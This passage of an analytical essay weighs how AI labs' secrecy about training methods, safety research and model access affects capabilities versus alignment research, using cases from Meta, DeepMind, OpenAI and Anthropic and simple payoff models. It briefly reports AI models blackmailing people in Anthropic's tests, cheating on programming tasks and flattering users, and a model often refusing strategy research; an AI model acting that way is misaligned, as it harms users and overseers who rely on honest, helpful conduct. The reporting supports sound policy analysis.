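Meta fell behind while its models were open and recovered after it closed them, but the timing doesn't prove that its open-weights strategy failed. Meta changed its leadership, staff and spending at about the same time as its policy on weights, and any of these could explain the recovery. The company had also been just as open with Llama 3.1, which did well, as with Llama 4, which did not, so openness alone can't explain the difference. At most, the timing shows that openness did not bring enough benefits to keep Meta near the frontier when other things went wrong.

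Others think openness helped Meta's rivals more than Meta. DeepSeek credited FAIR's paper as an inspiration for multi-token prediction in V3, and it used Llama to transfer R1's abilities to smaller models. The Next Web suggests Meta closed Muse Spark to protect its design while trying to catch up. Zuckerberg's view of the competition also seems to have changed. In 2024 he thought releasing a model gave away little because rivals would soon match it. In his 2026 essay he still says competitors copy innovations within months, but adds that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

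If a short lead is worth that much, Meta can keep most of its commercial advantage by releasing weights a few months late, which is close to what it now does. Help to rivals counts as a benefit for capabilities research as a whole, so Meta's results are a poor measure of how much secrecy harms the field.

Management and talent explain Meta's troubles better than openness does. The company made its largest changes to people and organisation, and LeCun's account also points to internal decisions. Meta's slowness to release a reasoning model suggests the same, because DeepSeek had already published a method and a working version built on Llama. However, bad management does not explain why Meta stopped releasing weights, since a new team could have built Muse Spark and released its weights. Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason for more caution, and the paid service suggests a commercial reason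 too.

Finally, the bet may not have been a fair test of open science, because releasing weights is different from publishing methods. Outsiders who have only the weights cannot easily improve the data or the initial training, and Meta had to redo both for each new generation, so many outside improvements to one Llama were of little use for the next. This objection is weaker for Llama 3.1, since Meta published much of its method, but that was only one model, and Meta changed its policy within two years. The companies that improved Muon published their methods and results as they went, and some of them got improvements back from competitors. Llama provides little evidence about whether Meta would have gained as much from doing the same.

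## What the labs' choices about publishing reveal

A lab decides separately whether to publish its training methods, its safety tests, its work in mathematics and so on, and these choices are evidence of what it thinks it loses by keeping work secret. A lab that withholds its work gives up outside criticism, some recruits and some goodwill. When those losses are large and rivals would gain little from the work, a sensible lab should publish.

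### What the leading labs release

The table gives the usual practice of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 and 2026. Most rows have exceptions.

| Kind of work | Usual practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Withhold or delay | DeepMind's six-month embargo |
| Training data | Withhold | OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but not its data |
| Architecture | Withhold for the best models, publish for some smaller ones | OpenAI described gpt-oss but not GPT-5 |
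| Safety evaluations | Publish, with omissions | Long reports on major new models |
| Interpretability | Publish | Google's Gemma Scope |
| Scientific applications | Publish results, often without the method | OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts |
| Open-weight models below the frontier | Some labs release them | OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 |

The labs are most secretive about whatever would help a rival train a better model. A safety evaluation helps a rival less, and the lab usually wants customers and regulators to read it.

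Anthropic set out its publishing policy in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), which divides its research into three kinds. The first, capabilities research, makes models better at tasks in general, and includes work on efficiency and reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic generally does not publish it because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The second, which Anthropic calls alignment capabilities, develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third, alignment science, studies how well those methods work and what goes on inside models.

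This reason makes sense only if published methods speed up other labs, so Anthropic presumably believes that withholding them slows the field at least a little. The policy also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, so it is hard to tell how much each motive matters. Anthropic gave up some commercial advantage early on, when it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It has also published training methods that it classes as alignment work, though it acknowledges that such methods are often economically valuable. But when it removed evidence from METR's report in 2026, its co-founder cited commercial sensitivity as well as the risk of speeding others up.

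The boundary between safety and capabilities research is also unclear. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research despite its commercial value, so a lab that publishes its alignment work will publish some capabilities research too.

OpenAI's open-weight models gave its rivals little they didn't already have. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a permissive licence. OpenAI said the larger one was about as good at reasoning as o4-mini, a small model it had been selling since April. Two days later it released GPT-5, which was considerably better, without releasing the weights.

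Google's open models may reveal more. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, Gemma 4 came from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3. The released files show outsiders Gemma's design, but not how Google prepared the data or which experiments failed.

### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on generative-AI papers that the company considered strategic.

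DeepMind researchers needed several approvals before they could publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former scientists said that DeepMind was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that made Gemini look weak beside models such as GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that research would have helped OpenAI fix the problems and might have led it to publish weaknesses in Google's models.

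DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. Nolan reports that it also said it was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Both statements are consistent with the scientists' account, since a lab can publish many papers and still delay its most useful ones.

The length of Google's six-month embargo fits a competitive motive. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, so a strong rival may well have found a method on its own by the time the embargo ends. Google's researchers can then publish and get recognition with little harm to the company's competitive position. The paper is still useful to smaller groups that would not have found the method alone. But the extra approvals may keep some papers from ever being published, and outsiders can't count those.

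Outsiders also can't tell whether the delayed papers include a very important one. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on that design, had surprised Google and led it to declare a "code red". Google therefore had good reason to think that openness could hurt its business.

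Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's publishing rules would hold back technological progress. She doubted that DeepMind would still release something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, so readily. More than 2 million researchers have used AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News, but AlphaFold is a doubtful example because the reported embargo covers generative AI and most of AlphaFold's users are biologists who do not compete with Google.

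A lab can also publish less science without withholding any. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors to other work over the preceding year, some to projects related to Gemini and others to different scientific fields.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI has been much more willing to share what its models produce than how it trains them. In July 2025 it announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked about the model's architecture, its training data and the cost per problem, and that OpenAI disclosed none of these.

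On 6 October 2026 OpenAI did something similar on a far larger scale when *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a public collection of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an internal model. The same model had produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the month before. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute used, and many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

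OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It didn't name the model or publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from one prompt to a single AI agent. Outsiders can check a proof, but they can't check that claim without the prompts and the model.

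An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped set up had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results. *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, points out that the group had also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on private models. The group was concerned that private models would create a two-tier system in which the labs outran everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

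OpenAI gave up little by sharing the proofs. A rival that reads them learns that a model can do this kind of mathematics, but hardly anything about how to train one. The rival might use the proofs as training data, since Lean can check them automatically, but 722 manuscripts are a small amount of text.

In return, OpenAI got corrections and follow-up work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three within a day because of errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says that OpenAI also revised 14 others, and that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. An earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, says that others had already built on a disproof the company shared in May.

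The Navier–Stokes result shows why outside checking matters. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper did not match its Lean proof, which outsiders could discover only because the company had published both. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

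Yet later that month OpenAI withheld a mathematical result too. On 26 October it released its model's work on two long-standing problems, the Kakeya conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis, but held back a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Five physicists were deciding what to do with the proof, and they first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. This looks like caution about a possible mistake, so a lab that withholds a result doesn't always expect rivals to use it.

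OpenAI also had commercial reasons to publish. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports OpenAI's statement that the company put millions of dollars of computing into famous unsolved problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's planned stock market listing may have been another motive. Its author also says a colleague found one paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it at once as a journal editor. A count of 722 manuscripts therefore overstates how much OpenAI gave mathematicians.

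### Why labs may withhold even when all of them lose

The labs' choices show that they expect to gain by withholding their training methods, given what their rivals do, but the field could still lose a lot from this secrecy.

In an example with invented numbers, two labs, A and B, each make 10 units of progress a year from their own discoveries. A lab that publishes gains 1 more unit through criticism and recruits, and its rival gains 6 from reading its papers. Each lab cares about both its own progress and being ahead, so its payoff is its progress plus its lead, or minus its deficit.

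| | Progress of A | Progress of B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Only A publishes | 11 | 16 | 6 | 21 |
| Only B publishes | 16 | 11 | 21 | 6 |
| Both withhold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If B publishes, A gets 17 by publishing and 21 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 6 by publishing and 10 by withholding. A is better off withholding in both cases, and so is B, so both withhold and get 10. Each would have got 17 if both had published, so secrecy reduces what each gets by 1 − 10/17, or 41 per cent.

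The labs in this example withhold only because they care about their lead. Let b be what a lab gains by publishing, s what its rival gains, and w the weight that the lab gives to its lead. Publishing changes the lab's payoff by

b − w(s − b)

The lab withholds when this is negative. With w = 1, as in the table, that happens whenever s is more than twice b. If the labs cared only about their own progress, w would be zero and both would publish.

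We can therefore infer something about the ratio of s to b from a lab's decision to withhold, but not the size of either. If b were 0.01 and s were 0.06, both labs would still withhold, and secrecy would slow them by only 0.7 per cent. But for a given b, a lab has more reason to withhold an idea the more that idea would help a rival, so labs will tend to withhold the ideas whose loss most harms the field.

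In reality labs meet the same rivals year after year, which could make openness easier to sustain. Suppose each lab publishes until the other stops, and then stops for good. A lab that stops first gains 4 in the first year and loses 7 in every later year. It should keep publishing if it values each year at least 4/11 (36 per cent) as much as the year before. But this works only if each lab can tell when the other is withholding, and a lab can't easily notice the absence of a method it has never heard of. Companies that release their weights can hide less, because anyone can inspect the architecture.

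### Labs behind the frontier

A lab that trails the frontier should have more reason to publish. Its rivals may already have something better, so s is small, and a little-known company can gain users, recruits and a reputation, so b is large. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit this pattern. Both publish detailed reports and borrow from each other, and DeepSeek's founder has said that the company loses nothing important by publishing. Meta now releases weights mainly for models other than its best. Alibaba released the weights of its earlier flagship models, but in September 2025 it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service.

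Google is an exception, because it introduced the embargo when investors worried that it had fallen behind OpenAI. Its Gemini 3 then outperformed every rival in late 2025, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), but by August 2026 its models could no longer compete with the best American ones. Google already had the reputation and customers that DeepSeek was trying to win, so it had less to gain by publishing. OpenAI was also close enough in capability to use Google's ideas quickly.

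Comparing leaders with followers provides weak evidence. Most of the companies that publish detailed reports about very capable models are Chinese, and they differ from the American labs in their access to chips, their investors and their customers. Publishing may also help keep a company behind if its competitors adopt its methods. Following one company as its position changes would provide better evidence, for example by showing whether Google relaxes its publication rules after falling behind or DeepSeek stops publishing its methods if it takes the lead.

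### Other reasons to withhold

Labs may keep work secret to prevent misuse as well as to protect a competitive advantage. The risk of misuse is a stronger argument against releasing a model's weights than against publishing most papers, because a lab can't take weights back or stop people from removing the safeguards. The same argument can apply to training methods if they would help others build equally dangerous models.

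Legal risk probably explains some of the secrecy about training data. Authors who sued Meta relied partly on its published list of sources, and Meta stopped naming its sources. DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights but keeps its data private. A desire to withhold whatever would help competitors most doesn't easily explain this choice, unless DeepSeek considers its data more valuable than its methods. It may, since better data seems to account for much of the progress in training efficiency.

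Staff time is a less convincing explanation. Writing a good paper can take weeks, and a lab may prefer to have its researchers improve the next model. This could explain why some of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts were so hard to read. But researchers have usually written most of a paper before a lab embargoes it, and OpenAI could have given GPT-4's number of parameters in one line of a long report.

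DeepMind's embargo is the clearest evidence of a competitive motive, because a delay protects a temporary lead over rivals. It does less to address safety or copyright concerns, since a method that is too dangerous to publish today will usually still be dangerous in six months, and a copyright problem will remain. The embargo could also protect Google's reputation, because Google may have replaced a Gemini model by the time a paper about its weaknesses appears.

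## Comparing the cost to capabilities research with the cost to alignment research

Frontier labs publish their safety research more readily than their training methods, which may limit how much secrecy slows alignment research. But many alignment researchers work outside the labs, and they need more than papers, especially access to the most capable models. The fourth premise of the reply, that secrecy slows both fields by about the same proportion, depends on how the labs' greater openness about safety compares with outside researchers' lack of access.

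### Safety research the labs keep private

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They came from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). After adjusting for joint authorship, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities.

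These figures can't show how much safety research the companies withhold, because outsiders don't know how much safety research the companies do. If safety is 16 per cent of their research, they publish it at the same rate as everything else, but if it is only 5 per cent, they publish it at about 3.6 times the rate of their other work. Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that total publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. When a company stops publishing its other research, safety's share of its publications rises even if it writes the same number of safety papers.

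*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, gathers accounts from people who have worked at the labs. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons, but "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company did publish most of its research relevant to existential risk, though his own freedom to publish might be unusual. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said that he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said that they could publish fairly freely, and that they were limited partly by the time it takes to write a paper.

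French-Owen and Gao could both be right, since they were describing different kinds of research. There is also little published research on practical risks. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers covered areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Only four papers in the collection addressed how companies moderate and filter what their models produce. The companies also hold the user logs and incident reports that outsiders would need to study these problems.

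The forum post suggests that a lab might hoard safety research to be the first to comply with a future law, or to hide a safety method that it considers too expensive to use. Its author thinks that most unpublished work probably stays unpublished because researchers lack time and many results are minor. One reader doubted that labs gain much by hoarding research on catastrophic risks, because each customer bears only a tiny part of a risk to all of humanity and so has little reason to pay more for a model that reduces it. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic got hostile press coverage after publishing tests in which Claude blackmailed people, which gives labs a reason to keep bad news to themselves.

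Makers of self-driving cars seem to hoard safety knowledge. The post cites a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people in the industry said their companies treated this knowledge as a competitive advantage. One complained that many companies' cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. But these companies can't put their cars on the road until they have shown that the cars are safe, so safety knowledge is worth more to them commercially than to an AI lab.

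### Outside researchers' access to models

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) comes closest to a survey of what secrecy prevents safety researchers from doing. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and examined 66 safety papers. Seven interviewees, all at universities, said that access to models often decided which projects they pursued. Eight said that they lacked information about the models they studied, such as how the developer had trained them, and that this limited what they could conclude. In one published case, a researcher explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later learned that the developer had not.

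The papers show how much access to models depends on where researchers work. The table gives the number of papers by company and university researchers, grouped by how they obtained the models they studied.

| | Own organisation's model | Online service only | Open model | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

None of the 19 papers on alignment methods or the 25 on interpretability relied only on an online service, whereas 5 of the 15 papers on evaluating models did. Evaluators can learn a lot from a model's answers, but alignment and interpretability researchers usually need to retrain a model or look inside it, and open weights let them do both. In 2023, when Bucknall and Trager did their research, open models were much further behind GPT-4 than the best ones are behind today's closed models. Their sample also began with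 papers from AI companies and a few safety organisations, so it probably overstates the companies' share of the field.

Lost projects are also an imperfect measure of lost progress, because a researcher who can't study the best model usually studies something else, as geneticists could when Celera restricted some genes. The loss is larger for research on abilities that only the most capable models have, which seven of the interviewees mentioned.

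Alignment researchers also use AI models as tools, so a lab that delays a model's release slows outsiders' other research as well as their study of that model. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, expects public models to lag 3 to 6 months behind the best internal ones. In the forecast of very rapid progress that it uses, the best internal model in June 2028 would make software research 2.8 times as fast as without AI, while a model three months older would make it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the speedups would be 84 times and 9 times. An outsider with the older model would work 29 per cent more slowly than an insider in 2028, and 89 per cent more slowly in 2029. The post notes that these numbers probably overstate the gap, because AI speeds up much of outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research. If progress is steadier than forecast, a three-month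 lag matters far less.

The post also suggested that safeguards on public models were probably not hindering safety researchers, but several commenters disagreed. One said that safeguards against cyberattacks had been "a huge issue" for work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from models that try to cause it. Another said that Anthropic's Claude Fable fairly often refused to help with strategy research. Some organisations that test models get better access. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards, but Apollo could not use Fable without its strict safeguards on AI research.

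Developers can also withdraw such access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide what access outside assessors get, and that it is often limited to asking the model questions. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though it gave access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from such testing.

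More openness from the labs would not remove every obstacle. Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics free or cheaper access to AI models or computing power. Seven did not report whether anyone used the access or what came of it. Lavinda had won 25 places for a research team, but 18 days after asking the university whether it could use them, had received only an automated reply. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts in AI safety and ethics ranked lack of time as the greatest barrier to research with human participants, followed by funding and access to participants. The survey did not cover secrecy, but its results suggest that some safety research would stay slow even if the labs published everything.

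### Differences between the two fields

Unlike most alignment groups, a large lab can make up for missing knowledge with computing power and staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, far fewer than OpenAI alone employs. It estimates that this workforce is growing by 21 per cent a year, and one reader guessed that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40 per cent. If that guess is right, capabilities labs are gaining staff faster, and their researchers will find it even easier to repeat what others have hidden.

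But some of those 600 people work inside the labs and have access to the labs' computers and private results. Small groups outside the labs also can't use everything that secrecy hides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is too much for independent groups to replicate one. A full recipe for GPT-5 would help Google more than a university with ten chips. The difference in resources is therefore a better argument that alignment groups lose more than capabilities groups from missing safety results and model access. It is a weaker argument that they lose more from missing training methods.

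Capabilities research also gets faster feedback from benchmarks and customers, whereas an alignment method can appear to work for years if it fails only in rare situations or with much more capable models. Some alignment problems do show up quickly, though. Customers complain when a model flatters them or cheats on a programming task, and researchers can count how often a safeguard fails. Even with good feedback, a lab can be missing an idea, so it could know that its model is worse than a rival's and still spend months finding out why.

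The need for outside checking seems to be the strongest argument that secrecy harms alignment research more than capabilities research. As Bostrom argues, developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about performance, and a company that finds a serious problem may lose money by reporting it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier developers don't give customers a documented safety argument for the model itself. A business that builds on the model would need one to show that its own system is safe.

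A lab could answer this objection without publishing its recipe by giving a few auditors confidential access to its models and records. This might be enough to check a particular safety claim, but it would help research less, because a lab can't know in advance who will have the next useful idea. *Beyond Release* (2025) similarly warns that a developer that chooses outside researchers by area of expertise may miss contributions it didn't foresee. The auditors' findings also don't help other alignment researchers unless the auditors can publish them.

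However, the labs are willing to publish safety research, so alignment researchers can learn more from the labs' papers than rival capabilities teams can. This advantage is smaller if French-Owen is right that OpenAI publishes little of its practical safety work, and it doesn't help researchers who need access to a model, but a fair comparison still has to count it.

Some methods serve both fields, so a lab that keeps one secret withholds it from both. A reply to *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check themselves. The commenter thought it made up much of the labs' safety research and was so useful for capabilities that the labs would probably not publish it by default. A method that stops models from cheating on tests would likewise make them safer and more useful.

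This overlap tends to bring the two fields' losses closer, but it doesn't make them equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten shared methods account for a third of the useful ideas in alignment research and a twentieth of those in capabilities research. If the labs hide all ten, alignment research loses a far larger share of its ideas. Rival labs could also rediscover the methods fairly quickly, while a small alignment group might never rediscover them.

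### A calculation for both fields

The earlier model of shared ideas gives a rough way to compare the costs. If L is the proportion of usable ideas that secrecy removes, and s is the share of a field's progress that comes from ideas, the cost of secrecy is

c = s × L

If five large labs each find 60 per cent of the available ideas and keep them secret, each lab misses 39 per cent of the ideas it could have used had they all shared. If ideas account for 30 per cent of the labs' progress and compute accounts for the rest, secrecy slows them by 0.39 × 0.3, or about 12 per cent. The 30 per cent is an assumption, since estimates of compute's share vary widely.

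In the same model, when ten small groups each find 10 per cent of the ideas and nobody shares, each group loses 85 per cent of the ideas. Small alignment groups can't buy much compute, so suppose ideas account for 70 per cent of their progress. Secrecy then slows them by 60 per cent, five times as much as it slows the large labs. For secrecy to slow both equally, ideas would have to account for only 14 per cent of the small groups' progress, or the groups would have to lose only 17 per cent of the ideas.

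That comparison is unfair, because it assumes that the small groups hide their work from one another. Most of them publish, and what they lose is whatever the labs' safety teams keep private. Suppose there are ten outside groups that each find 10 per cent of the ideas and publish all of them, and three labs whose safety teams each find 30 per cent. If each lab publishes a proportion f of its safety results, the number of ideas available to an outside group, out of 100, is

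100 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰ × (1 − 0.3f)³)

The figure is 88 if the labs publish everything and 65 if they publish nothing. The table shows the cost to capabilities research and to alignment research under different assumptions.

| | Ideas lost | Share of progress from ideas | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities labs, no leaks | 39% | 30% | 12% |
| Capabilities labs, half of missed ideas leak | 20% | 30% | 6% |
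| Alignment groups, nobody shares | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Alignment groups share, labs publish no safety work | 26% | 70% | 18% |
| Alignment groups share, labs publish half | 11% | 70% | 8% |
| Alignment groups share, labs publish four-fifths | 4% | 70% | 3% |

If nothing leaks between the capabilities labs, secrecy harms capabilities research and safety research equally when the labs publish about 28 per cent of their safety research. If they publish more than that, secrecy harms capabilities research more. If half of the missed capabilities ideas leak, the share at which the harms are equal rises to about 59 per cent. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the share they actually publish is above or below either figure.

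Changing the other inputs can also reverse the result. If ideas account for half of capabilities progress instead of 30 per cent, capabilities research loses about 20 per cent of its progress to secrecy, more than the outside alignment groups lose even when the labs publish no safety work. The labs' own safety teams lose less than outsiders, because each can use its private results as well as everything the outside groups publish. If no lab publishes safety work, such a team loses 14 per cent of its ideas, or 10 per cent of its progress on the same assumptions. The average loss across alignment research would then be between 10 and 18 per cent, close to the 12 per cent for capabilities research.

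The calculation so far leaves out access to models. If poor access removes a further proportion a of the outsiders' progress, their total cost is

c = 1 − (1 − sL)(1 − a)

When the labs publish four-fifths of their safety work, an access loss of about 9 per cent is enough to raise the outsiders' cost to 12 per cent. Bucknall and Trager's interviews make a loss of that size plausible, at least for academics who gave up whole projects, but they don't measure it. The loss would probably be smaller for researchers who can do their work on open models.

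Under these assumptions, if labs publish most of their safety results, withholding the rest gives little reason by itself to expect secrecy to harm alignment research more than capabilities research. The claim that alignment research suffers more is more convincing for outside groups whose work depends on closed models. The model used here also counts all ideas as equally valuable, so a lab that published nine minor safety results and hid a major one would look much more open than it was.

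### Three meanings of equal cost

If secrecy slowed both fields by the same proportion, the field whose research would take longer in the open would be delayed by more years. When secrecy reduces the rate of progress by a fraction c, research that would take T years in the open takes T/(1 − c) years. People who say that secrecy affects both fields "equally" could mean that it slows them by the same proportion, that it delays them by the same number of years, or only that it leaves the same field ahead.

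The table extends the earlier example, in which an open world would reach dangerous capabilities after 8 years and finish the necessary alignment research after 10. The last column shows how much of the alignment research is complete when dangerous capabilities arrive.

| | Dangerous capabilities | Alignment ready | Gap | Alignment research done in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years | 80% |
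| Secrecy slows both by 20% | 10 years | 12.5 years | 2.5 years | 80% |
| Secrecy delays both by 2 years | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years | 83% |
| Secrecy slows only alignment, by 20% | 8 years | 12.5 years | 4.5 years | 64% |
| Secrecy slows only capabilities, by 20% | 10 years | 10 years | None | 100% |

Delaying both fields equally slows capabilities research by a larger proportion. A two-year delay, for example, slows capabilities research by 20 per cent and alignment research by 17 per cent. Capabilities arrive first in each of the first four rows, but the gap ranges from 2 to 4.5 years, so we learn very little about how much harm secrecy does from knowing that it leaves the same field ahead.

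Equal proportional costs keep the ratio between the two rates the same. If alignment research moves at a rate A and capabilities research at a rate K, both become (1 − c) times as fast, and

(1 − c)A / (1 − c)K = A / K

Alignment researchers have 10 years instead of 8 before dangerous capabilities arrive, but they work at 80 per cent of their usual speed, so they complete the same amount of research. The extra two years would help only with work that secrecy doesn't slow, such as passing laws or building institutions to oversee AI.

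Those two years exist only if dangerous capabilities arrive later. Suppose secrecy removes the same proportion of ideas from both fields, but the capabilities labs make up the loss by buying more chips. Dangerous capabilities would still arrive after 8 years, but alignment research would be slower, as in the fourth row. The same would happen if secrecy encouraged investors to spend enough on capabilities to offset the lost ideas. Anyone who argues that secrecy gives alignment research more time therefore has to show that it slows capabilities research overall, even after any extra spending.

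The extra time would also be short if dangerous capabilities were already close. If secrecy slowed both fields by 12 per cent, two years of capabilities research would take about three months longer, while six years of alignment research would take about ten months longer. Some alignment research couldn't use even those three months well, because it needs models that don't exist yet.
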